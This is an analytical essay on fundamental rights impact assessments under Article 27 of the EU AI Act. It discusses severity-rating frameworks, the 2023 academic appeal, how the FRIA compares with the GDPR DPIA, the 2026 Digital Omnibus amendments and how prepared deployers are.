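Malgieri and Santos leave likelihood out on purpose. They argue that an assessor has to know what the interference is before asking how likely it is, and that likelihood is easier to work out because the methods for it are more precise. The first is a good reason to start with severity, but the AI Act defines risk as a combination of severity and likelihood, so the council would still need to estimate likelihood.

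The second reason is more doubtful. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, point out that even a 40 per cent chance of rain is ambiguous unless the forecaster specifies the event. Similarly, the council's speed test will almost certainly deprive somebody of an interview, but the chance that any one of the 80 applicants will lose an interview because of it is about one in five. Other models keep both likelihood and severity. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) combines them and then adds a balancing test, and *Assessing the Impact of Artificial Intelligence Systems on Fundamental Rights* presents FRIAct, a tool that uses them to calculate a score for each right in the Charter.

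Mantelero argues that safeguards should make prejudice to rights less likely, because merely softening its consequences would mean accepting some of it. On this view, assessors cannot tell from a severity rating alone whether a safeguard works. If the council gave disabled applicants extra time, some of Malgieri and Santos's ratings would improve, but largely because Malgieri and Santos count the people at risk under severity, whereas Mantelero counts them under likelihood, as "exposure".

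The framework may also count the number of people twice. Malgieri and Santos reply that scope covers everyone whom a breach could involve, while scale covers only those who suffer consequences. In the council's case, scope is 80 people and scale is 16. These are different measures, but the 16 are among the 80, so doubling the number of applicants would probably raise both. Malgieri and Santos admit that assessors cannot always separate the two. Their own example is a company of 50 people whose hiring policy discriminates against women. Confusingly, they measure scope by the number of employees affected, about ten, although the women turned away never became employees. Duration and reversibility also appear in two tiers each, so adding up the ratings would give them extra weight.

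Malgieri and Santos recognise that people's perceptions can be wrong. They cite guidance by the Danish Institute for Human Rights, which recommends that assessors take perceptions into account without treating them as decisive. In one of its examples, users believe that a platform has hidden their posts, when the posts were just unpopular. In another, users feel safe because a platform promises to anonymise their data, but it does this so badly that others can identify them. Malgieri and Santos suggest that social scientists could check whether a group's perceptions are reasonable, though they concede that relying on experts can make political choices look like scientific ones. Such a check might help with the first example, but the second needs a technical check.

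The most serious objection to the framework is probably that it starts by asking whether a rule was broken. The authors count staring at someone in a crowd as an interference, although it usually breaks no rule. A law might also allow the council to check the criminal records of everyone who applies to work with children. This would affect applicants' private lives even if the council followed the law exactly, but an assessor looking for an infringement might find none and stop. Gellert's definition of risk as non-compliance has the same weakness.

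Malgieri and Santos don't explain how an assessor should rate an interference that is lawful but severe, though their approach partly addresses the problem. Their rules include those that courts have developed when interpreting rights, and they say society's perception can help where no legislation identifies a specific violation. They also describe their list as non-exhaustive.

### Use since 2025

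*Click, Branch, Audit* (Sekwenz, Winkler and colleagues, 2026), a later toolkit that Malgieri wrote with six colleagues, partly fills this gap. It is for the Digital Services Act, which requires online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU to assess their negative effects on fundamental rights. The toolkit makes the three tiers part of a decision tree. The assessor identifies the right and the interference, applies a proportionality test to see whether the platform can justify the interference, and then rates its severity. A lawful interference is therefore at least recorded.

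The toolkit also changes the vocabulary. Sekwenz and colleagues use "infringement" to mean a violation, whereas Malgieri and Santos distinguish the two. They call the legal seriousness of a breach its "perception" dimension, and place people's perceptions under "impact". An assessor who used both papers could easily record the same fact under different headings.

Sekwenz and colleagues developed the toolkit through three expert workshops, with 4, 11 and 20 participants, using scenarios about two imagined users. Workshops this small can improve a design, but they can't show whether assessors in general would reach the same ratings.

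Two campaign groups had already referred to the article on the framework in their own assessment models when it was published, according to Leiden University's *New article*. They were the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law and AlgorithmWatch, which studies the social effects of algorithms. Their references suggest interest in the framework, but they are not evidence that its ratings are reliable.

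Gasiola and colleagues also favour putting severity first, but they worry about who does the rating. Providers and deployers have a reason to rate their own systems as less risky, because they then have fewer duties. Letting them choose the method as well may lead to what Gasiola and colleagues call "risk hacking". A framework without a formula is open to this, because a council that wanted Bram's answer could choose Bram as the assessor. A formula alone would not solve the problem, because the council would still supply its ratings. It would be safer for someone outside the council to check the ratings and the reasons for them.

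## What Article 27 requires, compared with the DPIA and with the Hub's demands

The Brussels Privacy Hub was asking for outside checks on organisations' assessments two years before Malgieri and Santos published their framework. On 12 September 2023, it addressed an open letter to the Commission, the Council and the Parliament, which were negotiating the final text of the AI Act. The Commission's 2021 proposal did not include a FRIA. The Parliament added it, according to Van Bael & Bellis' *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment under EU AI Act* (2024).

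### The 2023 appeal

Malgieri, Mantelero and Tiani launched the appeal because they feared that the negotiators would water down the Parliament's version. More than 100 academics had signed when the Hub announced it. Three days after the date of the letter, Werner (2023), in *Brussels Privacy Hub and Over 100 Academics Sign Appeal*, put the number at over 130, and later that month the Italian news agency ANSA reported more than 150. The letter made four main demands:

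1. clear parameters for assessing AI's impact on fundamental rights
2. public and meaningful summaries of the results
3. participation by the people affected, especially vulnerable people
4. a role for independent public authorities in the assessment, in audits or in both

The Italian magazine Agenda Digitale published the full letter with a list of signatories. The academics wanted private as well as public organisations to carry out FRIAs. They proposed that providers assess a product across all its potential uses, and that each deployer add an analysis of its own setting. They also wanted the FRIA to fit in with the DPIA and similar duties, partly to save companies time and money.

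The Hub's founders, De Hert and Kuner, signed the letter, as did Shoshana Zuboff, who wrote *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*. Hildebrandt and Bygrave also signed, although neither shares Malgieri's approach to grading severity. The signatories agreed that the law needed clear parameters, but probably would not have agreed on what they should be. The letter promised a more detailed report within days. That report might have had to settle the question, but the Hub does not appear to have published it.

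The Parliament's version, draft Article 29a, covered public and private deployers of nearly all the high-risk systems in Annex III. All deployers except small and medium-sized companies would have had to notify the national authority, involve representatives of the people affected as far as possible, and allow six weeks for replies. A deployer that could not find a way to mitigate the risks would have had to refrain from using the system. In autumn 2023, the campaign group Avaaz and its allies also urged the negotiators to keep the draft's coverage of all state and private uses in Annex III.

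The negotiators kept the FRIA but narrowed it. They removed most private companies from its scope, keeping only those that provide public services and some lenders and insurers. They also cut the rules on consulting people and on refraining from use.

### What a deployer has to write

Article 27 lists six things that an assessment must contain. The public hospital that wants software to rank applicants for nursing jobs would have to describe:

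- (a) the process in which it will use the system, such as choosing whom to interview
- (b) how long and how often it will use it, perhaps in four recruitment rounds a year
- (c) the categories of people likely to be affected, including applicants with career breaks
- (d) the specific risks of harm to them, taking into account what the provider has told the hospital
- (e) how people will oversee the system, for example who can overrule the ranking
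- (f) what the hospital will do if the risks materialise, including who is responsible and how applicants can complain

The hospital must finish this assessment before it first uses the software, and update it if any of the six elements changes. It must then send the completed official template to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the AI Act. A deployer may be exempt from this notification if the authority has allowed a system onto the market under an emergency procedure, for instance to protect public security.

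The list mostly requires the hospital to describe things. It includes no method for judging whether a risk is serious and no threshold for when a risk is too high. Item (d) also refers to "risks of harm", although the article begins by requiring an assessment of the impact on fundamental rights. Hildebrandt's objection to starting from harm therefore applies to the wording of the law as well as to assessment methods. But the opening sentence supports a broader reading, and it would be odd for a fundamental rights assessment to ignore a violation of a right, even if it causes no harm.

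Item (f) has a similar weakness, because it covers what happens after a risk has materialised. A complaints desk would satisfy part of it without stopping the software from marking women down. Pandit (2023), a computer scientist at Dublin City University, noted in December 2023, shortly after the negotiators reached a deal, that the list he had seen included no assessment of how to prevent the risks. The wording is also hard to reconcile with Mantelero's view that safeguards should make prejudice to rights less likely instead of softening its consequences.

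Article 26 does provide some protection. A deployer that has reason to think a system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, even when used as instructed, must inform the provider and the authority and suspend use. But this duty applies to systems already in use, whereas the Parliament's draft would have stopped the hospital before it started.

Article 27 also lets a deployer rely on an earlier FRIA "in similar cases", or on an assessment the provider has made. This saves work if ten hospitals use the same software in the same way. But it weakens the separate analysis by each deployer that the appeal called for. A provider's assessment might cover hospitals where recruiters read every application, and miss the risk in one where they look at only the top 50.

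### How a FRIA differs from a DPIA

The two assessments overlap, but neither contains everything in the other.

| | DPIA (Article 35 GDPR) | FRIA (Article 27 AI Act) |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Processing of personal data that is likely to put people's rights at high risk | First use of most Annex III systems by certain deployers |
| Rights covered | Rights and freedoms in general, but only where the organisation processes personal data | All fundamental rights, with or without personal data |
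| Necessity and proportionality | The controller must assess both | No express requirement |
| Consultation | The controller must seek the views of those affected "where appropriate" | Nothing in Article 27, and a suggestion in the preamble |
| Regulator | The controller must consult it if a high risk remains | The deployer must send it the results, but need not wait for a reply |

An organisation has to judge for itself whether its processing is risky enough to require a DPIA, though official lists give some help. For a FRIA, lawmakers have already made most of that judgement by listing uses in Annex III. This makes it easier for the hospital to know whether it must do a FRIA, but the requirement doesn't cover risky systems missing from the list.

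The omission of necessity and proportionality may be the more serious one. The hospital could describe its software, identify women with career breaks as a group at risk, name a manager to oversee the ranking and set up a complaints procedure. It would then have an entry for each of the six items without asking whether it needed to count career breaks at all. Arguably, no assessment of an impact on rights is complete without this question, since the Charter allows only necessary and proportionate limits on rights. A careful lawyer would probably read Article 27 as requiring the question, but someone filling in a form may not.

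In practice, the hospital will also have to carry out a DPIA, which should raise the question. DPD en xarxa's *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*, a 64-page form from Catalonia, combines the two assessments. It puts necessity, proportionality and the opinions of the people concerned in the DPIA part. A joint form can therefore fill some gaps in Article 27, but not for a system that uses no personal data, because such a system needs no DPIA.

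### The law and the four demands

Article 27 does not fully meet any of the Hub's four demands.

The Act comes closest to the Hub's demands on public summaries. Articles 26 and 49 require public authorities to register their use of most Annex III systems in a public EU database, and Annex VIII requires them to include a summary of the FRIA's findings. But banks and insurers do not have to publish a summary. Police, migration, asylum and border authorities, whose uses of AI include some with the gravest consequences for people, register their systems in a non-public part of the database and do not have to include the summary even there.

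Article 27 also partly meets the demand for independent authorities. The market surveillance authority receives the results of every FRIA, which is more than a data protection authority receives under the GDPR. But unlike the GDPR, Article 27 sets no period for objections before use begins, so the authority might not read the hospital's form until after the first round of interviews.

Article 77 of the 2024 Act gave public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, the power to request documents about high-risk systems. The 2026 amendments routed these requests through the market surveillance authority. In *The AI Omnibus* (2026), the campaign network European Digital Rights (EDRi) and eight other organisations warn that this could delay access and weaken independent oversight. They acknowledge that the new preamble preserves any powers the rights bodies have under other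 laws.

Article 27 does little to set clear parameters and provides no scale for the likelihood or severity of harm. Malgieri has responded to the final text mainly by trying to supply what it lacks, through his work on severity and on a practical method. Mantelero, who finds the assessment method underdeveloped, has done much the same. He intends the template elements in his 2024 article to be useful beyond the cases that Article 27 covers. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026), an advice note for researchers with EU funding, again sets out a procedure, from planning and scoping to risk analysis and management. It is not official guidance and does not bind deployers.

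Of the Hub's demands, participation was met least. Under Recital 96, part of the Act's preamble, deployers "could" involve representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil society organisations where appropriate. A recital can help a court interpret the law but does not create a duty. Article 26 does require employers to tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, and deployers to tell people when such a system helps make decisions about them. It does not require them to ask for those people's views. On participation, the FRIA is weaker than the DPIA, although the Hub had appealed for it to be stronger.

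Civil society groups are trying to use guidance to recover some of what Article 27 leaves out. Russo Botero and Scott (2025), in *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act*, call for participation in FRIAs and for transparency that would help others oversee and enforce them. They wrote for IA Ciudadana, a Spanish coalition of 17 organisations.

The Hub's workshop of 21 May 2025 had a similar purpose. According to the CPDP programme, the organisers planned to split participants into groups to see whether the draft method could help deployers assess the severity and likelihood of impacts "meaningfully - and easily". These aims conflict, because deployers can complete an easy form without assessing the impacts carefully. The session lasted 75 minutes, which was enough time to collect objections but hardly enough to see whether deployers could use the method on a real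 system.

The organisers do not appear to have published results from the workshop, but two of them, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) and the Danish Institute for Human Rights, published *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)* in December 2025. It presents a five-phase process, mainly for public authorities. The two organisations insist that the assessment should inform the decision to use a system instead of justifying it afterwards. AlgorithmWatch contributed much of the questionnaire. The guide is not a Hub publication, though ECNL thanks Malgieri for his input under his Leiden affiliation.

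### The case for a lighter duty

Some people think Article 27 already requires too much, and EDRi reports that industry pressed lawmakers to remove or replace the FRIA. The case for doing so has some merit. A public hospital may have to describe the same software, applicants and safeguards in two documents for two regulators, and copying text between them leaves its staff less time to test the software.

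Pandit's first impression in 2023 partly supports this argument. He saw little difference between a FRIA and a DPIA, apart from matters specific to AI and the requirement for human oversight. *Towards An Automated AI Act FRIA Tool That Can Reuse GDPR's DPIA* (Pandit and Rintamäki, 2025) later looked at how software could carry information from a DPIA into a FRIA.

The hospital could reuse much of its DPIA. The description of the recruitment process could serve for item (a) and perhaps item (b). The list of people would cover the applicants but might omit anyone whose data the hospital does not process. The DPIA could serve for item (d) only if the team that wrote it had looked beyond data security.

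This is a good reason to share information between the two documents, but not to abolish the FRIA. Without it, the hospital would still have to obey equality law, and it would probably be cheaper to discover the problem before buying the software than after a rejected nurse sued. The signatories of the 2023 appeal also asked for coordination with the DPIA, so the disagreement is about how much a deployer may leave out.

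### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Commission's November 2025 proposal for a Digital Omnibus on AI brought this disagreement back to lawmakers. The Parliament approved the amended text on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The EU published the regulation on 24 July.

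The Digital Omnibus on AI affects the FRIA mainly by delaying Article 27, which will now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the Commission had wanted the date to depend on whether technical standards and other compliance tools were ready, but the Parliament and the Council insisted on a fixed date.

The delay may last much longer for older systems. The high-risk rules will generally not apply to a type of system that was lawfully on the market before December 2027, as long as its design does not change significantly. A bank that keeps using such a system to score borrowers might therefore never have to carry out a FRIA for it. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make older systems comply. EDRi fears that providers will rush products onto the market before the December 2027 deadline.

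The Omnibus also changed how a FRIA relates to a DPIA. The European Union's *Article 27 Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems* (2024) required the FRIA to "complement" a DPIA that already met any of the obligations. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the amended text, which drops that wording. The deployer may now refer to the relevant sections of the DPIA or copy them into the FRIA.

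EDRi accepts that this could prevent duplication, but worries that deployers will declare that the DPIA covers everything and skip all or part of the FRIA. It argues that a good DPIA should consider all fundamental rights, but that the vast majority of controllers concentrate on data security. EDRi gives no figures for this claim, but it is consistent with what many critics say about DPIAs.

The wording of the law does not allow this shortcut. A deployer may cross-refer to a DPIA only "when conducting" a FRIA, so it must still conduct one, and only where the DPIA already meets the obligation in question. If the hospital's DPIA does not cover women with career breaks, a reference to it cannot satisfy item (d). Under the 2024 text, too, a DPIA could meet some of the obligations, so the legal change is smaller than it first appears.

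EDRi's concern is more convincing as a prediction about practice, because the deployer decides whether its DPIA is good enough, and the authority may see only a reference to a document it does not have. Much will depend on whether the official template requires deployers to answer each item separately and cite the exact DPIA passage they rely on.

Another amendment, the new Article 4a, could improve FRIAs. It allows deployers of high-risk systems to process sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity, when strictly necessary to detect bias that could harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. A deployer could rely on this provision to check whether software disadvantages disabled applicants. EDRi objects that the exception may make using sensitive data in AI routine. The Omnibus attaches conditions, including security measures and deletion, and does not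 oblige anyone to look for bias.

### Are deployers ready?

The best evidence on this comes from *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights. It draws on interviews with AI providers, deployers and experts in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden, as well as focus groups and interviews with people whose rights AI may affect. Riehle (2026) notes in *Assessing Fundamental Rights Risks in High-Risk AI Systems* that the research covered education, employment, migration, law enforcement and public benefits.

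FRA found that many who work with high-risk AI do not know how to assess or reduce risks to fundamental rights systematically. They often rely on human oversight as a safeguard, and their other measures have not been proven effective. This matters for item (e), because a hospital could name a recruiter to oversee the ranking without checking whether that recruiter ever overrules it.

Interviews like these reveal misunderstandings well, but they cannot show how common each one is across the EU. FRA's findings also do not directly address the Omnibus. Even so, they make it harder to trust deployers to decide unaided whether a DPIA already covers the rights at stake. They also give some support to the argument for delay, because deployers that do not know how to make an assessment will need guidance and practice to learn, whether or not the duty has begun.

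Some of that guidance now exists in draft. On 16 November 2026, the AI Office published a draft FRIA template and an explanatory notice, according to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*. The public can comment until 15 January 2027. The AI Office also invited deployers to volunteer by 4 December to try the template on one of their own systems, which should be a more demanding test than a conference workshop. It said it would seek a balance of sectors, sizes and countries if too many applied.

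Deployers will have to use the template once it is final, and the Commission plans to offer it as an online tool. The draft follows the six items in Article 27, so it can address necessity, prevention or consultation only through the questions under each item. FRA contributed to the draft. The Hub and its partners held a workshop to influence it, but it is less clear whether they did.

The DPIA may change as well. A separate part of the Commission's digital reform would amend the GDPR to replace the national lists of processing that does or does not require a DPIA with EU-wide lists, and to add a common template and method. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026) and must still negotiate with the Parliament. *Ranking* (2026), by the Austrian privacy group noyb, analyses more than 1,000 amendments that MEPs have proposed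 to the GDPR and the EU's rules on electronic privacy. Until the two sides agree, the existing Article 35 continues to apply. If they adopt a common DPIA template, how much of it a deployer can reuse in a FRIA will depend largely on its questions about rights other than data protection.
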